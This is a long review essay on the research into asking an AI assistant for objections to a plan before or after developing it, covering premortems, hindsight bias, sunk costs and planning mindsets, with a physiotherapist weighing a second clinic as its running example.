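Asking for ten objections may help less than asking for two. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested this on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable after learning that it happened. People listed either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, but listing ten made the bias worse. Listing ten was difficult, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other outcomes were possible.

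Psychologists call this an ease-of-retrieval effect. In an earlier experiment, people who recalled 12 examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six did. The feeling of effort seems to matter by itself. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes rated the known outcome as more likely.

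How people explain the difficulty of listing alternatives also matters. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed either 4 or 12 ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. Listing 12 increased their hindsight bias unless they blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

Ease-of-retrieval effects seem to be real but smaller than the published results suggest. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, a meta-analysis of 263 studies, found a medium-sized average effect and estimated that publication bias could account for up to a third of it. The feeling of ease explained only about a third to a half of the effect. One proposal for the rest is that people who struggle to list many thoughts on one side start thinking of the other side instead. Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for only two reasons, partly because asking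 for more could backfire. In informal trials, people asked for three tended to slow down at the third.

Working alone, the physiotherapist could set out to write ten objections, get stuck after four and decide that the clinic must be a good idea. With an assistant, she doesn't have to search for objections herself. The closest test of this difference predates chatbots. In *Subjective Experience Versus Content of Information in the Construction of Attitude Judgments* (Wänke, Bless and Biller, 1996), people wrote three or seven arguments for or against a policy or other issue. Writing three arguments moved their attitudes in the direction of the arguments, but writing seven, which was harder, did not. Other participants only read these arguments, and seven influenced them more than three did.

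The backfire therefore probably disappears when an assistant writes the list, but the opposite problem may arise. An assistant can write ten objections to an excellent idea, and a reader may give the idea up partly because there are ten. If the physiotherapist struggles to think of a tenth objection herself, that is at least weak evidence that she doesn't know of many. The length of the assistant's list isn't evidence of that kind, so it should count for very little. A form of the backfire could still occur if the last few items are far-fetched and she concludes that the assistant has run out of serious objections. That is a guess, because the readers in the 1996 experiment saw at most seven arguments, all written by people.

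Reading ready-made counterarguments can also undo a false belief. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, participants learned that a study they had read about was invented. Some then had to write at least three arguments for the opposite conclusion, while others read three and were given time to add their own. The paper presents the ready-made version as effective. A user who copies it would read the assistant's objections and then try to think of another.

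### Before or after the first answer

The car experts argued against a price they had already considered, and the volunteers whose calibration improved after writing one objection had already chosen an answer. On this point, the evidence favors asking for elaboration first. Once the physiotherapist has a plan with 60 appointments a week, she can ask why 60 might be wrong. If she asks for critique first, the plan's figures appear only in the last step, and no later prompt questions them.

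But objections may also help before someone chooses an answer. In the first experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 73 volunteers wrote every reason they could think of for and against both answers before they chose one. Calibration improved more than it did with a single objection in the later experiment, so thoroughness may have mattered more than timing. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers the volunteers rated at 90% or higher.

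The researchers also tested timing. They had 44 people write one reason for each answer before choosing, and compared them with the earlier group that had written a reason on each side after choosing. They concluded that the order made no appreciable difference. But neither version improved calibration significantly, so the comparison cannot show when a more effective exercise should take place. They also point out that people may have silently chosen an answer before writing anything.

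The physiotherapist may have done the same. If she already hopes to open the clinic, asking for objections at the start is a way of considering the opposite of her own view, even before the assistant gives her a figure. Objections at this stage can therefore test her initial leaning, but not numbers that only appear later in the plan.

A study of mock jurors provides stronger evidence for warning people early. In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) gave 132 online participants one of two short cases, about a speech that preceded two killings or a prank that led to a heart attack. Half first read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of events they know have happened, and a request to view the facts as someone who did not know the outcome. On average, the warned participants put the likelihood that the defendant's behavior would lead to injury at 41.9%, compared with 56.0% among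 those who got no warning. Conklin argues that past instructions mostly failed because jurors received them after the facts of the case, when hindsight had already affected their judgment.

The experiment cannot confirm that explanation, because nobody received the same warning after the facts. The wording may have mattered more than the timing. In one earlier study that Conklin reviews, people read either a short or a longer explanation of hindsight bias after the facts, and only the longer one, which called it unfair to use later information, worked. Conklin also had no group that judged the cases without knowing the outcome, so it is unclear whether 41.9% was more accurate than 56.0% or merely lower.

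The warning also differs from critique first because it described a bias and gave no arguments about the case. The physiotherapist's nearest equivalent would be a reminder, before she opens the plan, that its figures are guesses. She could add that to either workflow, but it might not reduce anchoring much. *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024) found that anchoring was robust and that forewarning did not change it. A 2021 replication of a study from *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* also found evidence against a benefit from forewarning when people had produced the anchor themselves.

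A more concrete precaution is for the physiotherapist to write down her own estimate before she sees the assistant's. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) studied eye doctors' views on using this step, and a prompt to consider the opposite, with an AI tool, but it did not measure the doctors' accuracy. If the physiotherapist writes 35 and then finds 60 in the plan, she can ask the assistant why each figure might be too high or too low.

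## Premortems, or explaining a failure that has not happened

A premortem goes further than considering the opposite, because people assume that a plan has failed and explain why. The physiotherapist would imagine that it is two years from now, the second clinic has closed, and a friend wants to know what went wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method for project teams. Such teams already have a plan when they start a premortem, so most research on the method is about elaboration first.

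### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a short meeting with these steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They include things they would normally keep to themselves for fear of giving offense.
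4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
5. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

The pretence in step 2 is meant to make it easier for people to speak up about weaknesses. Klein argues that many projects fail because people who know about a weakness are reluctant to mention it during planning. Once the leader has said that the project failed, anyone who names a weakness is answering the leader's question and no longer seems disloyal. McDermott (2023), in a blog post, recalls Klein demonstrating this reluctance at a conference workshop. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events.

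Klein gives two examples of premortems that brought out a crucial fact someone in the room already knew. One team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it. In another organization, an executive blamed the imagined failure on a lack of time to prepare a business case before an upcoming corporate review. Nobody had raised the deadline in a 90-minute kickoff meeting. Klein chose these cases, so they can't show how often a premortem finds something useful.

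Klein places the premortem at the beginning of a project, meaning before the work starts, not before the planning. Other descriptions are more explicit. *Conducting a pre-mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) puts it after the team has developed the plan and before the launch. According to a blog post called *The Premortem*, Klein proposes it for when an organization has almost made a decision but has not formally committed. An investor in FM magazine's *The premortem* introduces it about three-quarters of the way through due diligence, the checks that investors make before they buy into a company. By then his team has had serious discussions with the company's managers. The physiotherapist would reach the equivalent point after costing the clinic and before signing the lease.

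### What the 30% figure measured

Psychologists call this prospective hindsight, because people look back on an event that has not happened yet. Klein's article cites one piece of research for it, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to the online chapter *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality.

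This result suggests that if the physiotherapist can normally think of ten ways the clinic might fail, she would think of about thirteen by imagining that it had failed. The extra three might include the one that matters or be variations on the first ten.

Klein's article describes the same finding as a 30% increase in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". The word "correctly" turns a count into a claim about accuracy. To support that claim, a researcher would have to wait for the outcome, work out what had caused it and compare the causes with people's lists. A later passage on Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, goes further and credits scholars including Klein and Kahneman with evidence that the approach produces "better decisions, predictions, and plans". Product on Purpose, which publishes premortem instructions for AI agents, describes the 30%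 more carefully in its notes, as a number of reasons and not a measure of decision quality, and adds that nobody has validated the evidence for use with AI.

Even the increase in reasons may depend on which method the premortem is compared with. In an experiment at Michigan Technological University, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, either with a premortem or by imagining the worst case. The number of reasons did not differ significantly between the two methods, although the kinds of reasons did. In a follow-up with 82 people and a more complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons.

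An assistant will write as many reasons for failure as the physiotherapist asks for, so assuming that her idea has already failed can help her only if it produces different reasons or makes her take them more seriously.

### Effects on confidence

Most direct tests have measured how confident people feel about a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. The students worked under five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. The premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either list.

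The comparison with the cons-only list is the most informative because both groups were looking only for weaknesses. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the cons-only group, which suggests that treating the failure as certain has an effect of its own. But when the students went on to propose solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. So when a failure-first prompt ends with a corrected plan, reading the safeguards may restore some of the confidence that the failures removed.

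Klein helped test his own method, so independent replications would be valuable. The experiment also can't show whether lower confidence was better calibrated, because nobody carried out the plan. A student who lost confidence in a sound plan would have counted towards the premortem's success.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) tested whether imagining any certain outcome would have the same effect. They showed 53 students an email telling everyone at a university to change their password within five days, because of a possible security breach, or lose network access. One group did a premortem, imagining that this plan had failed completely and giving reasons. Another group imagined and explained complete success, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the others, with an effect size of 0.81, and only the premortem group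 differed from the control group. So the effect seems to depend on the imagined outcome being a failure as well as being certain.

In a second experiment, 43 students did the premortem either alone or with a group stage, and confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups. This result is mildly encouraging for someone who works alone with an assistant, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

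*Problems with Premortems*, by Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, reports the largest set of studies, which also found a side effect. The three preregistered studies and a pilot had 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted the results of basketball playoffs or fantasy football games, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Depending on the study, others imagined a good outcome (the researchers call this a "preparade"), considered the outcome without being steered either way, or skipped the exercise.

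The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with the preparade. But people who did it were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than their own skill or effort. The researchers call this a self-serving bias. Everyone had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing some research or revising their prediction, but the premortem did not affect whether they did.

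A cause outside someone's control can still be the right one. A basketball fan has no influence over the playoffs, and two of the reasons Klein quotes from a real premortem, a chief executive's retirement and a change in government policy, were also outside the team's control. How much the bias matters depends on what the physiotherapist wants from the exercise. If she has decided to open the clinic and wants a sturdier plan, "the economy turned" gives her little she can change, while "I tried to manage both sites myself" gives her a reason to hire a manager. If she is still deciding whether to sign the lease, a likely downturn is a reason to hesitate even though she can't prevent it. She could ask the assistant separately for failures with causes she controls and failures with causes she doesn't, so that outside causes don't fill the whole list.

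### Risks found and plans changed

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) studied the risks that teams identified. They recruited 101 experienced program managers and engineers, assigned them at random to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Every team received the same plan for upgrading a torpedo. The existing torpedo exploded only on contact, and a new fuse would set it off near its target. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

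A panel of senior academics then scored the teams' work. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The panel scored changes to the plan for creativity and usefulness. According to *The premortem*, the premortem teams found more high-quality risks and proposed more effective changes. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the comparison, reports that three of its hypothesis tests favored the premortem.

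The torpedo scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check the teams' lists against risks that the original planners had missed. The researchers called these "black swans", meaning risks that are hard to predict and potentially catastrophic, and the premortem teams were better at finding them. This result is the closest the research comes to supporting Klein's word "correctly", because it compares people's reasons with events that happened. But it covers only one historical case, and 101 people in teams of four to six make at most 25 teams. The study compared premortems with brainstorming, so a different critical exercise might have worked as well as a premortem.

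Evidence from workplaces points the same way but is weaker. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. It credits the method with greatly improving project teams' ability to identify risks, but that judgment does not show that the projects went better.

People don't always act on the risks they find. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members in total that held premortems early in a year-long project to make a video game. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One common worry was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, but few teams revised their plans to make the game simpler. The physiotherapist could likewise write "opened before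 we had enough staff" on her list and leave the opening date where it was. The study had no comparison group, so the teams may still have changed their plans more than they would have without a premortem.

### One test with real results

In a field experiment, 52 Army cadets worked in teams to plan and carry out six timed exercises. Each team used a quick premortem for half of the exercises and its usual military method of evaluating plans for the other half. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises.

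Since every team used both methods, the result can't simply be due to better teams having done premortems. This result is the strongest evidence here that a premortem can improve performance. But the cadets found out within minutes whether their plan worked, while the physiotherapist may wait a year or more to learn whether the clinic can pay its rent. The cadets also had to complete each exercise, so they could improve their plan but not decide against going ahead.

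*Could you be wrong* (2025) groups the premortem with other ways of asking people why they may be mistaken, and describes an experiment on accuracy by Herzog and Hertwig. People answered factual questions, considered how their answers might be wrong, and then answered again. Combining the two answers improved their judgments about ten times as much as combining a first answer with an ordinary second guess. Like the cadets, these people already had something to criticize, and the benefit came from using both answers rather than replacing the first with the second.

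### What an AI premortem keeps and loses

An assistant can write a convincing history of the clinic's failure in seconds. Klein discussed this in an April 2025 essay, "Can AI do pre-mortems for us?" According to You On AI Field Guide's *The Pre-Mortem Technique*, he found the output of language models "surprisingly good" and much quicker to get than the results of a meeting, which can take an hour or more. But he argued that a list of risks is only part of what a team gets from the exercise.

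According to the guide, Klein thinks an AI premortem lacks three social functions of a team premortem. The imagined failure makes it safer for a junior employee to point out a flaw in a senior colleague's project, a protection that is irrelevant to a model. A leader learns about the team from who raises which risk, and from what nobody raises. People who work through a failure together also develop a shared understanding that helps them coordinate if trouble comes. The guide reports that Klein still sees value in combining an AI's list with a team's own premortem, as long as the team still builds the analysis itself.

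Klein's objection has less force when one person is deciding alone. The physiotherapist has no boss to offend, and she can't learn about a team by reading a machine's list. But her staff may know things she doesn't. Her receptionist may have noticed that a third of the clinic's patients already travel from the next town, so the new site would take some business from the old one. The crucial facts in Klein's examples, about the laptops and the corporate review, were also things that someone would have had to tell an assistant. If the assistant's list makes the physiotherapist feel that she has covered the risks, she may never ask the receptionist.

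Researchers have only begun to compare the concerns that people and AI models raise about a plan. In *Adaptive Planning*, Veinott and Lehman (2024) compared students' reasons for a plan's failure with an evaluation of the same plan by GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. They present their qualitative case study as a first step. Comparing lists can show whether people and models raise similar concerns, but testing whether a model's list improves decisions requires an experiment in which people read the list and then decide.

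*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) comes closer to that, although it did not use a premortem. Teams listed the possible impacts of a planned AI product, including its risks and ways to reduce them. For a chatbot companion, teams with AI help listed 48% more impacts than teams without it and scored higher on six of eight quality measures, but not on uniqueness or novelty. For a specialised medical product, the AI-assisted lists were at least as good as the others, but not clearly better. In the torpedo study, the premortem helped teams find risks that were easy to overlook. AI help may be a poor substitute for that if it mainly adds familiar risks, though the two studies used different tasks and measures.

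The teams tended to turn to the AI when they were out of ideas or short of time. One participant said that under pressure people became "less critical of what the tool said". The physiotherapist, with a landlord waiting for an answer, could easily be under similar pressure.

Klein's concern about teams also has some early support. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) observed twelve researchers in three teams during a 100-minute project. They saw private exchanges with AI tools replace shared decisions. The teams logged 33 exchanges, 27 of them with no record of what anyone decided to do with the output. Sankaran and Banerjee note that a missing record does not prove that nobody evaluated the output. Their pilot also cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the deadline.

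The confidence experiments also don't show whether reading reasons for failure has the same effect as writing them, because the participants wrote their own. Writing "I could not find a second physiotherapist" may make a failure feel more real than reading the same sentence in a list. If so, an assistant's premortem could be longer than the physiotherapist's own and still reduce her confidence less. This is another reason for her to write her own list before she reads the assistant's.

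Like any request for objections, a premortem prompt will produce reasons against even a good idea. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a paper on forecasting, includes a prompt that could be adapted to make the exercise more balanced. The prompt states that the consensus forecast turned out to be badly wrong and asks for two explanations, one in which the forecast was too high and one in which it was too low. The physiotherapist could ask why the clinic closed within two years, and then why she came to regret turning the unit down. In the second story, a rival might have taken the lease and filled the appointment book by spring. Neither story is evidence about which outcome is more likely, but asking for both is less likely to push her towards caution than asking only about failure.

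### Premortems before there is a plan

The students judged a lockdown policy, the engineers worked on a torpedo upgrade, the cadets and game developers examined their own plans, and the sports fans made a prediction before imagining it going wrong. These studies therefore support criticizing a plan once it exists. They do not show that objections help before anyone has developed the idea, and they do not compare early objections with later ones. Asking an AI assistant to imagine how an undeveloped idea failed uses Klein's question at a stage where researchers have not tested his method.

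The plan can be short, however. The password plan in Keysor and colleagues' experiment fits in one sentence, and imagining its failure still lowered confidence. "Lease the unit by the station, hire one physiotherapist and open in September" has about as much detail. Before the assistant developed anything, the physiotherapist could write that sentence herself and ask why the plan failed, which would be close to asking for critique first. But she could not get criticism of details that did not exist yet. The team with the slow algorithm found its problem because it had already chosen the algorithm and knew which laptops would run it.

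Some evidence suggests that language models plan better when they think about failure first. *SIMMER* (2026) tested a prompt that tells a model to foresee failures before it writes a plan. Across 100 tasks, GPT-5.4's plans contained an average of 1.48 fewer failures than with an ordinary prompt. Of that reduction, 0.58 came from latent failures, which do not show up immediately. Irreversible failures, the rarest type, fell by 0.18 per plan from an average of 0.55. The ordinary prompt did not ask for foresight at all, so the comparison does not show whether the same checks would have worked as well on a finished draft. The test also did not involve a person deciding whether the plan was worth carrying out.

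## Whether developing an idea commits people to it

A premortem is useful only if people are still willing to hear that their plan is bad. The main argument for asking for objections first is that people may no longer be willing once they have developed the plan. Suppose the physiotherapist asks the assistant for a plan, spends the evening adjusting staff numbers and opening hours, and emails the result to her sister. When she asks for objections afterward, she may treat each one as a problem to solve rather than a reason to stop, because she now has a plan to defend.

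Developing the idea could commit her to it in several ways. She has spent time and perhaps money. She has worked out how the clinic could succeed, which may make success seem more likely. She has also moved from asking whether to open it to asking how, which may make her more optimistic in general.

Even if developing an idea commits people to it, this supports asking for objections first only if the user decides whether the idea deserves a plan before she develops one. If she reads the objections, develops the plan and then decides, she is as attached to the plan as she would be if she had asked for objections afterward, and she read the objections longer ago.

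### Money already spent

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. The organizational psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated it in 1976 with 240 students, who made decisions for a fictional company with falling profits. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development, while the rest read that someone else had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined, and decided how to divide another $20 million. The students gave the chosen division the most when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly.

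Attempts to repeat Staw's result have had mixed outcomes. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found no escalation in the choices of 365 Polish speakers, who invested more in the more promising division. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for the result. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists another attempt from 2022 with a mixed outcome.

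In the original experiment, Staw asked the students who had made the first decision to write a brief justification for it. Białek and colleagues left this step out of the Polish experiment, partly because elaborating on a choice can improve people's memory of it, which would confuse the result. This difference bears on when to ask an assistant for objections, because writing down why a division deserves the money is a small piece of development. The writing may have committed Staw's students more than the responsibility did. The two experiments can't settle this, because they also took place in different countries more than 40 years apart.

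In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival started selling a plane that also evaded radar and was faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the funds on finishing their own plane. Other students read that the airline had spent nothing on such a plane, and that an employee suggested using the last $1 million of the research budget to develop one. Only 10 of 60 agreed.

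Past spending also affected how people judged the plane's prospects. Of two further groups, the one told that the airline had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, and the one told that it had not put the chance at 34. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or people raised their estimate to fit the decision. Part of the difference may also be sensible, since a plane that is 90% complete is more likely to fly than one that has only been suggested.

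In a field experiment, the researchers randomly assigned buyers of theater season tickets to pay the full price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with about 3.3 in each discount group. In the second half, the groups no longer differed significantly. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because only 54 people took part, the overall comparison of the three prices was not significant, and the two significant comparisons used a lenient one-sided test.

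Arkes and Blumer's explanation is that people do not want to appear wasteful. In another scenario, students imagined owning a printing company and being offered a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. Of those told they had just bought delivery trucks, 77% took the offer, compared with 53% of those told they had just bought a different press, although the competitor's press was the same proportional improvement on what they had in both cases. For the second group, buying it would have made the earlier purchase look like a waste. Similarly, the physiotherapist might carry on with the clinic because dropping it would mean she had wasted her evening.

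People may not have to be personally responsible for an investment to feel committed to it. When the airline belonged to somebody else, 64% of students recommended finishing the plane, compared with 85% of those who imagined running the company. But in a scenario about two ski trips, there was no significant difference between people who had paid for the trips and people who had won them on the radio. Taking a course in economics did not reduce the tendency to stick with an investment.

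A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, covering more than 160 studies, found strong evidence that past investment of time or money is linked to persistence. In some experiments, people responsible for starting a failing project evaluated information about it in a way that favored reinvesting, and this bias accounted for part of their escalating commitment. This suggests how people might come to resist objections raised later. Past spending may also make people think first of reasons to continue, which would fit Ting and Wallsten's application of query theory to sunk costs.

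### Time and effort

An evening with an assistant takes the physiotherapist's time and effort but hardly any money. In 2001, the marketing researcher Dilip Soman reported that people mostly ignore time they have already spent. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated three of his studies with 821 Americans. In one, people imagined that they had invested more in a ticket for a play than in one for a rock concert, although they preferred the concert. Of those who imagined investing money, 48% chose the play, compared with only 13% of those who imagined investing time.

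Another scenario is closer to the clinic. People imagined entering a competition with a rocket engine design, then learned that last year's winner had also worked on a rocket engine. They could complete the engine or use the same resources to complete a solar-powered pump. Some read that they had already invested heavily in the engine, and others read nothing about past investment.

| Study | Resource | Chose the engine after investing in it | Chose the engine with no past investment |
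|---|---|---|---|
| Soman (2001) | Money | 55.1% | 24.0% |
| Soman (2001) | Time | 20.4% | 19.0% |
| Petrov and colleagues | Money | 31.0% | 10.9% |
| Petrov and colleagues | Time | 34.5% | 7.1% |

In the newer and larger sample, having already spent time raised the share of people who chose the engine by 27 percentage points. Having spent money raised it by 20 points, and the two effects did not differ significantly. So time can commit people to a project, at least in an imagined case, though about two-thirds of those who had invested still gave up the engine.

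In *Sunk-Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, Cunha and Caldieraro (2009) had 69 students compare five gadgets by adding up their ratings, which some saw as whole numbers and others as fractions such as 14/2. The fractions took about 25 seconds longer. Students who had added fractions were more satisfied with their choice, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less inclined to switch to a slightly better new gadget, whose ratings totaled 32 against 31 for the one they had chosen. When the new gadget's total was 37, the extra effort made no difference.

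In a second experiment, 137 students chose a pen to take home. Some had to collect the ratings from four separate pages, which made the choice harder, while others saw all the ratings on one page. When the researchers offered a slightly better pen, 27% of the first group switched, compared with 67% of the second. About 73% of both groups switched to a much better pen.

If the pattern is real, putting effort into a choice makes people less responsive to minor objections but not to serious ones. After an evening's planning, the physiotherapist might dismiss a warning about parking but still listen to evidence that the town has too few patients. That is a milder problem than the argument for asking for objections first implies. However, it is surprising that 25 seconds of arithmetic could cause these effects, and in 2010 the psychologist A. Ross Otto reported three failed attempts to replicate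 them.

### When persisting makes sense

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that many decisions to stick with a project are reasonable even though they look like sunk-cost errors. Switching has drawbacks, past work can change the value of the remaining options, and people learn from seeing things through. The essay describes an imaginary program that avoids the sunk-cost error by always moving to the most valuable option, but it never finishes anything because, like people, it overestimates new projects. Someone who can get a new plan from an assistant in a minute could easily keep switching in the same way.

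The essay also argues that the most convincing cases come from organizations, where the causes may not be psychological. Britain and France kept funding Concorde, the supersonic airliner, although the British government privately regarded it as a commercial disaster. Political and legal issues made it impossible for either country to pull out. The physiotherapist has no such partner and can drop the idea by not signing the lease. According to the essay, the meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues covers several behaviors. Some people persist to protect their image and others because they lack information or alternatives, and greater awareness of the bias would not address all of these causes.

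The physiotherapist may be more enthusiastic after an evening of planning because she found out that she can afford the rent and that a former colleague wants the job. Her added confidence would then be justified, and researchers who measured only her commitment would mistake the effect of this new knowledge for bias. To show that developing ideas does harm, they would have to find that people became worse at telling their good ideas from their bad ones after developing them.

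### Explaining how it could work

A plan may raise people's confidence in an idea even when they have invested nothing in it. In a 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, the psychologist Derek Koehler argued that people become more confident in a hypothesis whenever a task requires them to treat it as true. To explain how something could happen, they temporarily assume that it does. The assumption affects how they see the problem, how they interpret the evidence, and where and how long they look for more.

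Lee Ross and colleagues showed this effect in 1977. They gave people the case history of a psychiatric patient and asked them to explain an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide. People then judged that event to be more likely, even when they knew it was hypothetical. The physiotherapist does something similar when she works through a plan for the new clinic. The plan describes how the clinic finds patients, hires staff and covers its rent, so to follow the plan she has to assume that the clinic opens.

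Some evidence suggests that explaining how a plan could succeed adds little to people's confidence in it. Imagining success had no significant effect in the password experiment by Keysor and colleagues, and neither did writing a supporting reason in the calibration experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. This may be because people who like a plan are already thinking about how it will work, in which case the effect could be larger for someone who is undecided. The password experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

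The remedy for this effect is also better suited to developing the idea before asking for objections. In 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that people became less biased towards an outcome they had explained after they also explained a different one. The physiotherapist can do this by reading how the clinic might succeed and then asking how it might fail. If she asks about failure first, the last explanation she works through before deciding is how the clinic might succeed.

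### From whether to how

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer and his colleagues argue that planning changes how people think, even about matters unrelated to the plan. They say that people weighing whether to act are in a deliberative mindset, and people planning how to act are in an implemental mindset. In a typical experiment, people in one group consider the pros and cons of a personal decision they have not yet made. People in another group write down the steps of a project they have already decided on, including when, where and how they will carry out each one. Both groups then do an unrelated task.

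Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney (1989) gave people a button and asked them to judge how much control they had over a light with it. People who had just been planning were more likely to overestimate their control than people who had been weighing a decision. Shelley Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) found that people also viewed themselves and their own risks more optimistically after planning than after deliberating. If these results apply to the physiotherapist, an evening spent planning how to open the clinic could make her more optimistic about her abilities and about a bank loan that the plan does not mention.

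But unlike her, the planners in these experiments had already made their decision. Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Ratajczak (1990) studied people who were still undecided, and found that planning how they would carry out a decision brought them closer to making it. This is consistent with the argument for critique first, although people can move closer to a good decision as well as a bad one. All of these experiments were done before psychologists routinely preregistered their studies, so they are suggestive at best until someone repeats them with large samples.

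### When the assistant does the work

In most of this research, people made the choice or did the work themselves. An assistant can write the clinic plan in about a minute. If effort creates attachment, the physiotherapist should find this plan easier to abandon than one she wrote over three weekends. She also wastes less work by dropping it. By this reasoning, assistants have weakened the case for asking for objections first, because developing an idea no longer takes much effort.

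Research on writing with AI offers some support. Joshi and Vogel found that people felt less ownership of text they had written with AI, and that making them write longer prompts restored some of it. The physiotherapist could become more attached to the plan if she writes a detailed brief and then revises the staffing six times. However, people can feel that a text is their own and still be willing to give up the idea it describes. The second clinic was also her idea before the assistant wrote anything.

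People can also become committed to work that someone else started. Organizations often try to prevent escalation by having a new person make the later decisions. But Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, found in three experiments that new decision-makers who felt a psychological connection to the previous one invested further in that person's failing program. A user might feel some connection to an assistant after an hour of friendly conversation, although these experiments did not test connections to machines.

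The effects of explaining and planning may also persist when an assistant writes the plan, because neither depends on effort. An assistant's plan can include a floor plan, a staff rota and a date for the first appointment, and these details may make the clinic easier to picture than the physiotherapist's own notes would. So she could feel less attached to the document but more confident that the clinic will work. To separate these effects, researchers could have some people write a plan, others read an assistant's, and others do neither, then give everyone the same objections.

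Once she acts on the plan, she faces ordinary sunk costs again, such as a surveyor's fee or a deposit on the unit. These are the same whoever wrote the plan. She should ask for objections before she pays for anything, whether she does so before or after the assistant develops the idea.

### Whether models escalate too

The assistant that writes the plan usually also writes the objections, so it matters whether models stick with failing projects too. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted Staw's experiment and ran 6,500 trials, all on OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have surpassed. When the model played an executive deciding alone, it did the opposite of escalating, giving a declining division less if it had chosen that division itself (an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million) than if a predecessor had ($5.18 million).

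The model's results as an adviser don't show that it was weighing costs and benefits sensibly. It endorsed none of 500 proposals to put more money into a failing division, but it also endorsed only 12.6% of proposals to move money out of one. It endorsed 86% of proposals to move money out of a division that was doing well.

The results changed when two copies of the model discussed a failing investment for three rounds before deciding. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy had the final say and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were peers. These figures need confirmation because the paper's results are inconsistent. The paper reports that one division received an average share of 0.462 in the unequal pairs and 0.992 in the equal ones, but 0.487 across all pairs, where the average should be about 0.73.

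In the final study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. The executive held stock options tied to the division, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. But the stock options alone would give such a person a selfish reason to favor the division, and the researchers compared the result only with an even split, not with what the model chose when the pressures were absent. The study therefore can't show how much of the extra funding was due to past commitment.

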